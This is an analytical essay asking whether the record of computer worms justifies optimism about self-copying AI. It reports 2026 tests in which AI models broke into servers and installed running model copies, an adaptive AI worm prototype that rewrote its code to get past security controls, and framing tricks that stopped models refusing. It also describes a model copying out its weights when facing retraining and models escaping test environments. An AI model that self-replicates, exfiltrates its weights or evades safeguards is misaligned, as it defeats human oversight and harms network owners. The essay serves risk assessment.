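A mix of systems protects an organisation as long as the worm can attack only one kind. Maersk's Linux computers and mainframes escaped for this reason. A determined attacker could add exploits for other systems, much as the Morris worm carried code for two types of computer. Each addition takes more work, so a mix of systems would stop a lone hacker more reliably than a state.

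Working by hand is the hardest defence to defeat with software, because a worm can't encrypt a paper form or a hand-operated switch. When Sandworm cut power to part of Kyiv in 2016, the grid company switched to manual control and restored it within 75 minutes, as Maschmeyer describes. But manual work needs trained people and intact machinery, and it is slow, as English hospitals found during WannaCry. Malware can also damage the machinery. Stuxnet broke machines while the operators' screens looked normal, and the Kyiv attackers tried to disable the devices that protect grid equipment.

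Lost time does little damage only when the interruption is short and other companies are still working. Customers with several other suppliers lost little to NotPetya. An attacker who wanted lasting harm would hit competing suppliers together and attack again during the repairs. Delays to orders and medical treatment would then cause bankruptcies and deaths.

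## How would self-copying AI differ from these worms?

A self-copying AI could find a new way into a computer after a patch closed the old one, which no worm from Morris to NotPetya could do. It would also be far larger and slower, and the more capable models need hardware that few computers have. In 2026 tests, AI systems broke into weakly protected machines and set up working copies there, but none of the tests included active defenders.

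AI could add to the danger from worms in three ways. People can use it to write ordinary worms. A worm can use an AI model to decide how to attack each target as it spreads. An AI system can also copy itself for its own ends, with no person directing it. The table compares a classic worm with programs that consult or carry a model. A GPU is the kind of chip that runs most large AI models.

| | Classic worm | Worm that calls on a model | AI that copies its own model |
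|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 376 bytes (Slammer), 4,000 (Code Red) | a small program, with the model elsewhere | about 119 GB for one model tested in 2026 |
| Hardware | any vulnerable computer | any vulnerable computer, if it can reach a model | a powerful GPU, or many cheap devices together |
| Ways in | one or a few, fixed at release | chosen for each target | chosen for each target |
| After a patch | cannot use that flaw | can try another flaw | can try another flaw |
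| Doubling time | 8.5 seconds (Slammer, published figure) to 3 hours (Conficker) | about a day and a half in one test | about an hour at best, or days on cheap devices |

### People using AI to write ordinary worms

A worm written with AI can be just like WannaCry or NotPetya, but more people could build one. Many people willing to release a destructive worm seem unable to develop a powerful enough exploit, and AI could supply it.

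Halstead and Righetti asked 13 forecasters and eight security experts what would happen if AI made elite exploits widely available. Their median estimate of the chance of at least one worm doing $10 billion or more in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Expected damage from all data-damaging worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. Halstead and Righetti themselves conclude that if AI let a quarter of moderately skilled attackers develop such exploits, the extra damage would plausibly be billions of dollars a year.

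The respondents' dollar figures look high compared with past damage. A fivefold rise to even $10 billion implies that they expected at least $2 billion a year without the new capability. The two worms of 2017 probably cost $11 billion to $14 billion together, or little more than $1 billion a year averaged over the 2010s, and no worm since seems to have come close. The respondents may have expected AI to help attackers somewhat even without the new capability. Because there were so few respondents, the direction of the change deserves more weight than its size.

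Some of the study's timelines already look too slow. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) note in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in 2026, found and exploited real vulnerabilities by itself and escaped from an isolated test environment. Whether moderately skilled attackers gain the same ability depends on who can use such models and with what safeguards. The surveyed experts disagreed about which release and safeguard policies would reduce the risk most.

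### Worms that call on a model

The best evidence on worms that choose their own attacks comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, which describes a prototype built at the University of Toronto and partner institutions. The researchers released the worm 15 times into an isolated network of 33 virtual machines that imitated a company's servers, workstations and smart devices. Each time, it ran for seven days without human help. The worm used an unmodified open-weight model from 2025, which anyone can download and which fits on a single GPU.

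On average, the worm gained administrator control of 23.1 of the network's 33 machines, or 70 percent, and installed a working copy of itself on 20.4, or 62 percent. The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations. The researchers also say the worm exploited 73.8 percent of the network, but that figure is the share it exploited of the 31.3 vulnerabilities it had correctly identified.

Most of the machines did not need a GPU, because a copy of the prototype worm on a weak device sent its queries to a copy on a machine that had one. At the start, the worm relied on GPUs outside the network, which represented machines infected earlier. Whenever it took over a machine with a GPU, it also installed its own model there.

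The worm used published advisories to exploit three vulnerabilities that became public after the model's training had ended. WannaCry's victims had two months to install a patch, but victims would have much less time against a worm that can turn an advisory into an attack within days. The worm also attacked through many known flaws, including the one EternalBlue exploits, so a worm of this kind might not need a new, highly sophisticated exploit.

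The prototype sometimes rewrote its own code to get around a machine's security controls, though the researchers had not instructed it to improve itself. WannaCry's copies, by contrast, kept checking the same web address after Hutchins had registered it.

The conditions strongly favoured the worm. The researchers had planted at least one exploitable weakness on every machine, and no defensive software was running. A real network would mix weak machines with well-protected ones, which matters more for an AI worm than for a random scanner. Slammer could make thousands of guesses a second, so failed guesses didn't matter. The prototype has to use model time to study each machine, so if only one in ten had a usable weakness, it would waste most of that time.

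It also spread slowly, growing from one machine to about 21 in seven days, which means it doubled every 38 hours on average. It may have grown faster at first, before it ran short of easy targets in such a small network. Its makers left out features for hiding, so the tests cannot show how long a stealthier version would go unnoticed.

### Copying the model itself

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported the first widely noticed case of AI models copying themselves. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and Fan (2024) tested two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 72B. Llama made a running copy of itself in 50 percent of trials and Qwen in 90 percent. But the models copied themselves to a separate filesystem they could already access, so they did not have to break into anything. A critique published a few weeks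 later, *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, also found gaps in the statistics. In a second Fudan study, in 2025, a model less than half the size succeeded in 70 percent of attempts, again with access to the target from the start.

In 2025, Black, Stickland and colleagues tested five leading AI models on 86 tasks covering parts of self-replication, such as obtaining computing resources and copying model weights. They found no credible threat of self-replication, though the models succeeded at many parts and were improving rapidly. They did not test whether a model could complete all the parts in a row.

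In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by giving each model a single prompt telling it to break into a web server and install a working AI model there. The table gives the share of attempts that ended with a copy that answered requests. The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused the task, so the last column adds them back.

| Model doing the work | Model it copied | Success, without refusals | Success, all runs |
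|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Qwen | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | itself | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | itself | 33% | 27% |

The much-quoted rise from 6 to 81 percent is therefore a rise in how often models installed another model's weights, not their own. Claude and GPT run on their developers' servers and have no access to their own weights, so they installed Qwen's. Only the Qwen models copied themselves, and the best of them succeeded a third of the time.

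The rise also came mainly from models getting better at installing the copy, rather than at hacking. Claude Opus 4 gained full control of the target in every run, but usually failed to move the weights or start the copy. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often and was much better at the installation. The targets were too easy to show progress in hacking, because each was a web application that the researchers had written with one simple flaw, no defences and a server login stored where an intruder could find it.

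Copies could make further copies. In the most realistic trial, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada and spread to the United States, Finland and India, using a different flaw each time. The three hops took 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first prompt. If every copy kept succeeding at that rate, the number of copies would double about once an hour, faster than Conficker but slower than Code Red. This is a best case because each copy already had the name of its next target, and the target had a suitable GPU. In a separate series with the larger Qwen model, the success rate fell to 9 percent on the second hop and 6 percent on the third.

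A copy of a self-copying AI spreads no further if it refuses the task, an obstacle no earlier worm faced. In tests, Qwen3.5-122B refused in 78 percent of runs on the third hop. Refusals offer little lasting protection with open-weight models, because anyone can retrain such a model to remove its safety training. Even without retraining, describing the attack as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation was sometimes enough to prevent a refusal.

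### Small models on household devices

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic warned that self-copying AI might soon no longer need powerful GPUs. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) suggest that small models may be months away from being able to spread across devices such as smart ovens and TV boxes. They expect such a program to spread slowly, doubling every few days, but to be hard to shut down because it would have no centre.

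Zhou and Freeman report that a model with 9 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) got an AI model running on eight of nine types of hardware. They also split a 26-billion-parameter model across 15 Android TV boxes costing about $55 each, and it ran at 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second.

At that speed the 15 boxes produce roughly 1,000 words an hour. An attack that needed 100,000 tokens of planning and commands would take three days, which fits the expected doubling time. Each working copy would occupy 15 devices, any of which its owner might unplug.

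In the experiment closest to a worm, an AI agent tried to spread across eight cloud computers that imitated Android devices. GLM-5.2, a larger open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight in four of five trials. No other open-weight model in the test completed the process. Small models could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that when small models left notes for later copies, their success rate at the setup task rose from 45 percent in the first generation to as much as 84 percent in later ones.

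Gregory Kurtzer, chief executive of the software company CIQ, replied that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still did not support the headline. The researchers had used their own software to start the agents and instruct them to spread, and the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds that the model directing the spread ran on a separate server because the imitation devices were too small for it.

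Kurtzer is right about the experiment, and Zhou and Freeman concede most of his point. According to Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, they call their result an upper bound and write that "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator". Their warning depends on a forecast that small models will match GLM-5.2 by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate, and they describe the date as a rough estimate. Even if the forecast is right, small models will only have matched a result obtained on devices without passwords.

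Saxton's own experiment shows that the smallest models are still unreliable. He put a 1-billion-parameter model on the cheap computer that controls some of his lights and gave it a list of three devices it could use. It issued a command to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and did not exist.

### Would an AI copy itself without instructions?

In all the 2026 tests, the models tried to spread because the researchers had given them that goal. There is less evidence on whether an AI would try to spread for its own ends.

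Air and colleagues review several earlier experiments. In one, over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they had access to a computing cluster and were under pressure to keep a service running. In another, researchers trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that its developer would retrain it to comply with harmful requests. When given an opportunity, it tried to copy its weights out in 35 to 80 percent of trials, compared with 0.5 percent without that training. Both experiments gave the models a reason to copy themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, but success rates on its replication tasks rose from 5 to 60 percent between 2023 and 2025.

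A leading commercial model would also have to steal its own weights from its developer and find machines able to run them. An open-weight model would not have to steal its weights, since they are already public.

An AI with its own aims would lack some of the motives that have held attackers back, such as fear of the police. In the sceptical essay *AI Replication*, security researcher Rohlf (2024) concedes that the threat of arrest would probably not deter an AI agent. Such an agent might still have reason to avoid notice, because people would try to remove it, and it would have little to gain from wrecking computers it needed to run on.

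### Size, cost and detection

In October 2024, Rohlf gave the main technical objections to autonomous AI replication, which he judged extremely unlikely in the short to medium term. He argued that large models need particular GPUs, which most computers lack, and that an AI agent on the Internet cannot study remote systems closely enough to find flaws in them. He also argued that no model of the time could exploit software reliably.

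His point about ability is out of date, as the tests of 2026 show, and his point about access is partly out of date too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its models, including Mythos 5, had got into real organisations' systems during security tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the Internet. Anthropic first described three incidents and later found a fourth. No model copied itself in these incidents, but they show that AI can also break into systems that weren't built as test targets.

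The hardware objection has held up better. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory is finding servers that have a suitable GPU and that current open-weight models can break into. The Toronto researchers note that the two classes of GPU they used have shipped in the millions, whereas WannaCry could run on some 400 million computers. Copies that carry a capable model may therefore have around a hundredth as many potential hosts, before excluding those that are well defended.

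There are several ways around the shortage. Weaker machines can use a model running on stronger ones, as in the Toronto prototype, and models that fit on one GPU are improving quickly. An AI could also rent hardware. A GPU that can run Qwen3.6-27B costs $1 to $2 an hour, and Rohlf puts the average ransomware payment in 2024 at about $5 million, enough to rent roughly 300 to 600 of them for a year. But rental companies could cut off the AI if they identified it, which is harder to do with stolen machines.

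The size of a model's weights slows the spread more than it prevents it. Sending 119 GB takes about 16 minutes at a gigabit per second, which is common in data centres, but 13 hours over a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent instead downloaded the weights from a public website, although nothing had suggested that it do so. *Personality Self-Replicators* describes a way to spread without copying the weights. Agents built with frameworks such as OpenClaw get their character and instructions from text files of about 50 KB, so they could copy only those files and use a model hosted elsewhere. If that model belongs to a commercial provider, the provider can shut off the account.

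Large transfers and busy GPUs are also easy to notice. Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, compared the Palisade test environments to "soft jelly" and said the results might look far less frightening in a company with even a medium level of monitoring, according to Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade, however, said the world was rapidly approaching the point where nobody could shut down a rogue AI.

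Air and colleagues reply that large transfers are routine wherever people work with AI, and that different copies used different transfer methods and settings, so defenders could not look for a single pattern. Each copy also took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies took a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. At an hour per attempt and a 6 percent success rate, a copy would need about 17 hours to produce a successor and could make 14 in 10 days.

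That calculation assumes an endless supply of easy targets, and the 10 days cover intrusions of all kinds, many of them harder to detect than a program that takes over a company's GPUs. An AI worm's slowness would also give defenders time to study it and respond, which Slammer's victims never had. At one doubling every three days, the worm would need two months to grow from one copy to a million. Defenders would have more trouble with household devices, because hardly anyone monitors them.

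### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Rohlf expected AI to give defenders a significant advantage and attackers only a marginal one. David Lie, a University of Toronto professor who did not work on the prototype, told Scientific American (*Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm*) that the offensive and defensive uses are "mirrors of each other", because a model that can find a hidden weakness can also help to fix it. The prototype's makers propose adapting it to find and repair weaknesses in an organisation's own network. They also recommend stricter separation between parts of a network, which would slow a worm whichever flaw it used.

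A defender has some advantages in such a race. A company can give its AI the source code and full access to its machines, while an attacker's AI has to work from outside. The defender can also run the largest models, while a worm that depends on stolen hardware can only run a model that fits on it. Repairing a flaw in widely used software also removes it for every attacker.

Patches still have to be installed, though, and that has usually been the slow step. It was slow with Code Red in 2001, and many servers still run outdated versions of PHP. Attackers can also learn where a flaw is from the published patch, and the Toronto prototype could already use such information. AI will favour defenders most where updates install automatically, and least on old servers and cheap devices that nobody maintains.

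## Does the record of worms justify optimism about self-copying AI?

The record is good evidence that worms with fixed instructions do far less than catastrophic damage, but weak evidence about self-copying AI. Seventeen major worms are too few to rule out a sizeable risk even from the next ordinary worm. None of the 17 combined the aim of doing as much harm as possible, the means to do it, and the ability to find new ways into computers.

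### The optimistic argument

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People have released self-copying programs for decades, some of them with hostile intent.
2. The costliest outbreak cost about 0.01 percent of a year's world output.
3. Defenders learned from these outbreaks, and major ones became rare.
4. Self-copying AI is similar enough to worms that the same limits will hold.
5. Therefore, self-copying AI will probably do limited damage too.

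Johansmeyer (2024) argues in *Why Natural Catastrophes Will Always Be Worse than Cyber Catastrophes* that cyber losses have a ceiling, though he does not discuss AI. Natural disasters cost about $4.3 trillion between 1998 and 2021, nearly 14 times as much as the cyberattacks in his dataset. WannaCry reached around 150 countries and, by his figures, cost $4 billion, while Hurricane Ian cost about $100 billion despite hitting mainly Florida and the Carolinas.

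He thinks this is because people can undo the damage from a cyberattack much more easily than the damage from a natural disaster. In 2015 hackers cut off power to 230,000 people in Ukraine for up to six hours. Hurricane Ida left 1.1 million people in Louisiana without power for more than a week because it destroyed over 22,000 poles and 5,261 transformers. Johansmeyer writes that this difference "appears to have created an upper limit for economic effect". A year later, *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) added four recent events that together cost $8 billion to $10 billion, and concluded that the gap had widened.

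Rohlf connects worms to AI by treating them as an earlier example of programs that copied themselves across security boundaries, and he asks what limited the worms.

Others draw the opposite conclusion from the same comparison. *Managing AI Risks* (2023) warns that AI systems might copy themselves across the world's servers "as computer worms do", and that people would struggle to stop sufficiently skilful systems. An online essay, *You can't just unplug superintelligence*, notes that some malware kept its connection to its controllers through peer-to-peer networks or constantly changing domain names, and argues that an AI could do the same. Conficker used both methods, and it was still on millions of machines a year after its release. But by then it was doing almost nothing with them, so a program can be very hard to remove without being very destructive.

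### What 17 worms can rule out

Suppose every major worm has the same chance p of becoming a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that n worms in a row cause no catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean record would be a surprising stroke of luck. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that luck would have a probability of only 5 percent. Setting (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives

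p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

The answer depends heavily on which worms count as similar cases. The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, 1/(n + 2), a standard way to estimate the chance of something that has never happened in n trials.

| Cases counted | n | 95% upper bound on the chance per worm | Laplace's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All major worms, 1999–2017 | 17 | 16% | 5% |
| Worms that damaged data | 4 | 53% | 17% |
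| WannaCry and NotPetya | 2 | 78% | 25% |

The table shows only that the clean record is too short to prove the risk is small. Its numbers are not forecasts. The upper bound is the highest risk that fits reasonably well with the record, and the true risk could be far lower. Laplace's rule assumes that every value of p from 0 to 100 percent was equally likely before the first case, which is a very pessimistic starting point for catastrophes.

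People have released far more than 17 worms, which is a fair argument for optimism. The list leaves out less costly worms, but it would certainly have included a catastrophic one. It would take 299 worms without a catastrophe to bring the upper bound on the risk down to 1 percent, and the true number of worms is probably higher. But most of the extra cases are experiments, copies of older worms and programs that hardly spread. They help to estimate the risk from a worm picked at random, but are much less useful for estimating the risk from one whose makers are capable and determined.

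We can also estimate the risk by counting years instead of worms. No worm has caused a catastrophe in the 38 years since the Morris worm, which puts the upper bound on the chance of one at 7.6 percent a year.

The cases are also less independent than the formula assumes. WannaCry and NotPetya used the same leaked exploit within seven weeks of each other. If they count as a single trial, the upper bound rises from 78 to 95 percent, which rules out almost nothing. Most of the major worms before 2005 spread by email, so they repeatedly tested much the same defences.

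### Extrapolating from the size of past losses

Fitting a power law to the losses from past worms takes into account how far they fell short of catastrophe, which a count of catastrophes ignores. In a power law, the chance that a loss exceeds x is proportional to 1/x^α, so a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely if the exponent α is 1 and a hundredth as likely if α is 2.

Suppose n worms have occurred and the next one comes from the same process. Any of the n + 1 worms is equally likely to be the largest, so the next one breaks the record with probability 1/(n + 1). If it does, it exceeds k times the record with probability 1/k^α. Multiplying the two gives

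1 / ((n + 1)·k^α).

For n = 17, k = 10 and α = 1, the result is 1/180, or about 0.6 percent. This table uses NotPetya's $10 billion as the record.

| Size of the next worm | Loss | α = 0.7 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10 times the record | $100 billion | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.06% |
| over 100 times | $1 trillion | 0.2% | 0.06% | 0.0006% |
| over 1,000 times | $10 trillion | 0.04% | 0.006% | 0.000006% |

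A loss of $10 trillion would be about an eighth of world output in 2017. The chance of such a loss differs by a factor of several thousand between the outer columns, so the choice of α matters more than anything else in the calculation.

The loss data are too poor to settle whether the record of worms justifies optimism about self-copying AI. *The Economic Impact of Extreme Cyber Risks*, from the American Academy of Actuaries, says that reliable information on truly extreme losses is scarce.

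Infection counts give a rough estimate of α instead. Halstead and Righetti list eight worms with at least a million infections. In a power law with a minimum of one million, 1/α equals the average of ln(infections / 1 million). This gives an α of 0.6 to 0.8, depending on where the Storm Worm falls in its range of 1 million to 50 million. With only eight cases, the true value could easily be above 1. Losses also don't track infections closely. The 0.7 column is therefore a plausible case rather than a measurement.

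If α is 1 or less, the average of past losses is a poor guide to future ones. A power law with an exponent this low has no finite average, because rare, enormous losses outweigh all the others. The size of the world economy limits real losses, but their average can still jump when the next very large event arrives. Johansmeyer reports in *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend* that the average loss per event fell from $14.8 billion to $13.1 billion after he added the four recent events, but this offers little reassurance if α is low.

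The same problem affects Johansmeyer's dismissal of the Lloyd's scenario in which an attack on a payments system costs $3.5 trillion. He finds it hard to believe because the loss would be more than ten times the total from all past cyber catastrophes. By his figures, the largest single loss was MyDoom's $67 billion, so the loss in the scenario is 52 times the record. With 21 past events, the formula gives a chance of 0.09 percent per event if α is 1 and 0.3 percent if α is 0.7. At one event a year, that is roughly 0.4 to 1.4 percent over five years. He is right that such a loss is unlikely, but its size compared with past losses does not make it implausible.

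The yearly risk also depends on how many worms appear. If each major worm has a 1/180 chance of causing a loss above $100 billion, the yearly risk is 0.1 percent at the rate typical since 2005, one major worm every five years. At the earlier rate of two a year, it is 1.1 percent. If AI let many more people build such worms and 20 appeared each year, the risk would be 10.5 percent, even if no single worm were more dangerous than before.

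### When the next case is different

All these formulas assume that the next case comes from the same process as the earlier ones. An insurer with records of 17 kitchen fires can estimate how bad the next kitchen fire might be, but those records are much less useful for predicting the damage from an arsonist who returns after the fire crew leaves.

A base rate depends on which past cases the forecaster considers similar, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, collects reference classes for the risk from AI that surpasses people at most tasks. He writes that some people consider such classes the best starting point for a forecast, but he acknowledges that this kind of AI is in a real sense unprecedented.

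Self-copying AI belongs partly in the same class as past worms. Like them, it needs vulnerable computers, uses networks that defenders can disconnect, and has to spread faster than people remove it. But patching one flaw does not stop it from trying another, as the prototype in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* did in the laboratory. The record contains no outbreaks of programs that can do this, so n is zero and the formulas give no useful bound.

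### Does it matter that worms had no aims?

A common objection to the optimistic argument is that worms had no goals. WannaCry's copies stopped running when a certain web address responded, even though this defeated their makers' purpose. The computer scientist Bengio argues in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that the most likely dangerous AI systems are those that pursue goals. Such a system would look for another route when one was blocked.

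The reply is too simple in this form, because the people behind the worms did have aims. Stuxnet's makers wanted to break centrifuges at Natanz, and NotPetya's wanted to paralyse Ukraine. Both worms served those aims well, yet did limited damage to the world as a whole. A purpose alone therefore doesn't make a self-copying program catastrophic.

But these aims were narrow, and neither required global damage. Halstead and Righetti distinguish between intended harm, harm that attackers foresee but do not seek, and unforeseen harm. They think much of NotPetya's damage may have been accidental. They know of no state that released a worm purely to cause global destruction, and of no terrorist group that released a major data-damaging worm.

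The table compares several worms, and the laboratory prototype of 2026, on the three properties that a worst case would need.

| Program | Aim of doing the widest possible harm | Means to destroy data widely | Could find a new way in by itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILOVEYOU, 2000 | doubtful | partly, since it corrupted documents | no |
| Slammer, 2003 | unknown | no payload | no |
| Conficker, 2008 | no, profit | yes, through its makers' updates | no |
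| Stuxnet, 2010 | no, one plant | no, its payload fitted only certain equipment | no |
| WannaCry, 2017 | no, ransom | yes | no |
| NotPetya, 2017 | no, Ukraine | yes, in the networks it reached | no |
| Toronto prototype, 2026 | no, research | not tested | yes |

No program has all three. The small losses therefore do not show what would happen if one did.

People who want to harm everyone are rare, and an optimist might say this is why the combination is missing. But the survey estimates suggest that in almost any year some hobbyists would be willing to release a destructive worm, and that hardly any of them could build one. If ability is what has been missing, AI could supply it. Bengio points out that once a recipe for a dangerous AI system is widely available, one or a few people who want mass destruction are enough to cause it. His scenario involves AI that is generally more capable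 than people, so it does not describe the small models that copied themselves in 2026.

States could also give an AI a broader aim. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, expect governments to build AI agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these services gives a state leverage over its enemies. A government might set up such an agent to retaliate automatically if an attack destroyed its leadership. If the agent escaped control, it would already have a destructive purpose and the tools for it. Dubber and Lazar acknowledge that there is no public evidence of a fully autonomous agent of this kind, and that choosing and carrying out the final attack is the step AI does least reliably.

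An AI could also develop aims that nobody gave it. Bengio argues that a system may adopt harmful intermediate goals, such as acquiring more computing power, to achieve a harmless final one. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, the philosopher Boudry finds this kind of argument weak and speculative, but takes natural selection seriously as a source of selfish behaviour. If copies differ slightly and pass on their differences, those that spread best will become the most common.

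Selection would be more likely to favour copies that spread quietly, leave their hosts working and are hard to remove than copies that destroy things. Such copies could still do great harm by stealing money or occupying computers that people need, but they would be different from a worm built to erase as much data as possible.

### Better defences

Optimists answer that defenders will improve too, as they did after 2003. Some of the reasons Rohlf gives for the decline of worms would also hold back self-copying AI, but others depend on features of worms that it would not share.

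| Why worms declined, according to Rohlf | Would it hold back self-copying AI? |
|---|---|
| Powerful exploits became too valuable to use in a worm | less so if AI makes them cheap to produce |
| Protections such as memory randomisation make flaws harder to exploit | partly, since these obstacles remain for any attacker |
| Defenders detect outbreaks and seize the domains worms use | partly, since copies that need no central address have no domain to seize |
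| Computers on the Internet became less alike | only a little, since an AI can choose its attack for each target |
| Attackers came to prefer stealth | only if the AI or its user wants to stay hidden |
| Users install patches sooner | yes for known flaws, but not for unpatched ones |

Defenders can also run larger models than an AI can run on stolen machines. In Insurance Journal's *Mythos Myths* (2026), an insurer's chief executive objected that alarming case studies assume a company has no defences and does nothing in response, and said that "the good guys are holding a lot more of the cards". He called this a personal view of a fluid situation, and his company sells insurance to the firms he was describing.

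The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, published a less confident assessment. Pérez-Cruz's *A Mythos moment?* agrees that the most advanced AI strengthens defence but warns that the costs are unequal and may favour attackers. The outcome depends on who has access to the best tools and enough computing power to run them. A bank may have both, but the owner of an old web server, where a self-copying program can run, probably has neither.

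Defences also improved only after several major worms had spread, so the improvement depended on surviving the early attacks. Waiting for an attack before improving security is tolerable when the attack costs a few billion dollars. Halstead and Righetti limit their risk model to the first large attack, partly because the reaction to it is so hard to predict. The attack could serve as a warning and lead to better security, or it could inspire imitators.

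The prospect of better defences therefore gives good reason to expect that known flaws in well-run networks will become harder to exploit, but much less reason to expect that every neglected device will be safe before a capable self-copying AI appears.

### The shortage of hardware

The optimists' best answer at present is that a self-copying program cannot create the chips it needs. Dubber and Lazar argue that software agents escape the physical limits on weapons because they need no fuel, ammunition or maintenance. That is true of a tiny worm like Slammer, but an AI model needs memory, processors and enough electricity to run them.

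The online essay *The Agentic Clusterfuck* argues that an independent AI that had to earn money to pay for its computers could not compete, because any company could start a new AI worker for less than the independent one needs to keep running. The same would be true in crime, where cartels and intelligence agencies would have the same advantages. This is a good argument against an AI that rents its hardware, but it does not apply to one that steals computing power, and the essay itself describes AI-driven worms as practically inevitable.

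The hardware limit is also weakening as small models learn to set up AI servers on ordinary devices, a danger Ahmed (2026) reported in *Anthropic Warns Small AI Models Could Power Self-Spreading AI Worms*. Some attacks might not need new hardware. The discussion of *Adaptive Agentic Worms Are Here*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes self-copying prompt injections, which are pieces of text that make an AI agent follow an attacker's instructions and pass the text on. These attacks would use the victims' own agents, so the attacker would not have to install a model anywhere.

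Even a lasting shortage of chips would limit the number of copies more than the harm each copy could do. NotPetya needed only one computer with the right login to bring down Maersk's network. An AI that reached a few thousand well-chosen organisations would be a small outbreak compared with Conficker, but could cost much more.

### Human attackers adapt too

Networks have always faced human attackers who can change their plans. If clever, persistent attackers have not caused a catastrophe, an AI of similar ability might not either.

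Among the worms, Conficker is the best test of whether defenders can contain an opponent that adapts. Its makers rewrote it to get around the blocked domains and kept control of many machines, but the damage stayed small because they wanted money. This is evidence that an adaptive opponent can survive countermeasures, but not that defenders could have contained one intent on destruction.

Human skill is also scarce in a way that an AI's skill might not be. Very few people can develop an elite exploit. Conficker's makers needed weeks to write each new version, and every machine then ran the same one. When an AI copies itself, it copies its skill, so if it could develop elite exploits, a thousand copies on suitable computers could study a thousand networks at once.

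This advantage exists only if the copies are good at hacking. The open-weight models that copied themselves in 2026 tests broke into deliberately weak targets, and no one has shown that they could match a professional team against an active defence. The comparison with human attackers is reassuring for models at that level, but it becomes less so as open-weight models improve.

### Would the damage still be reversible?

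The ceiling Johansmeyer describes depends on people being able to repair the damage. According to Bermuda Reinsurance Magazine's *Convergence 2025*, he said at a 2025 industry conference that the "big one" was not coming because cyber war does not work. He called cyber damage "easily reversible".

Most worm damage has been repairable, but repairs last only if the attacker does not return. The Morris worm and Code Red both reinfected machines during repairs, until defenders closed a small number of known holes. If a program could find other holes, a company might restore its systems from backups and lose them again the next week. The cost of an outbreak would then depend on the time needed to remove every copy, as well as the time needed to restore the data once.

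An AI could do some kinds of harm without damaging computers. *Managing AI Risks* mentions AI systems that acquire money, influence important decisions or take control of the computers behind banking, supply chains and armed forces. Restoring a backup does not reverse a bad military decision. Actuarial Review reports that the head of cyber analytics at the broker Guy Carpenter considers the irreparable effects of some AI mishaps a new kind of failure. Worms almost never caused such harm, so losses from worms do not put an upper limit on it.

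### Which premises survive

The premise about history is true, but most of the programs it covers could not destroy data. The premise about losses also holds, since even the estimated worst-case loss for 2017 is a tiny share of world output. Defenders did learn, but mostly how to stop programs that used the same few methods everywhere.

Ordinary worms that people write with AI's help are similar enough to past worms for the record to apply. They would face the same patches and run out of vulnerable machines in the same way, although there might be many more of them. The record does not apply to an AI that can replace a blocked method with a new one. The main reasons to expect limited damage from such an AI are that suitable hardware is scarce and the models that fit on ordinary devices are weak, both of which could change within a few years.
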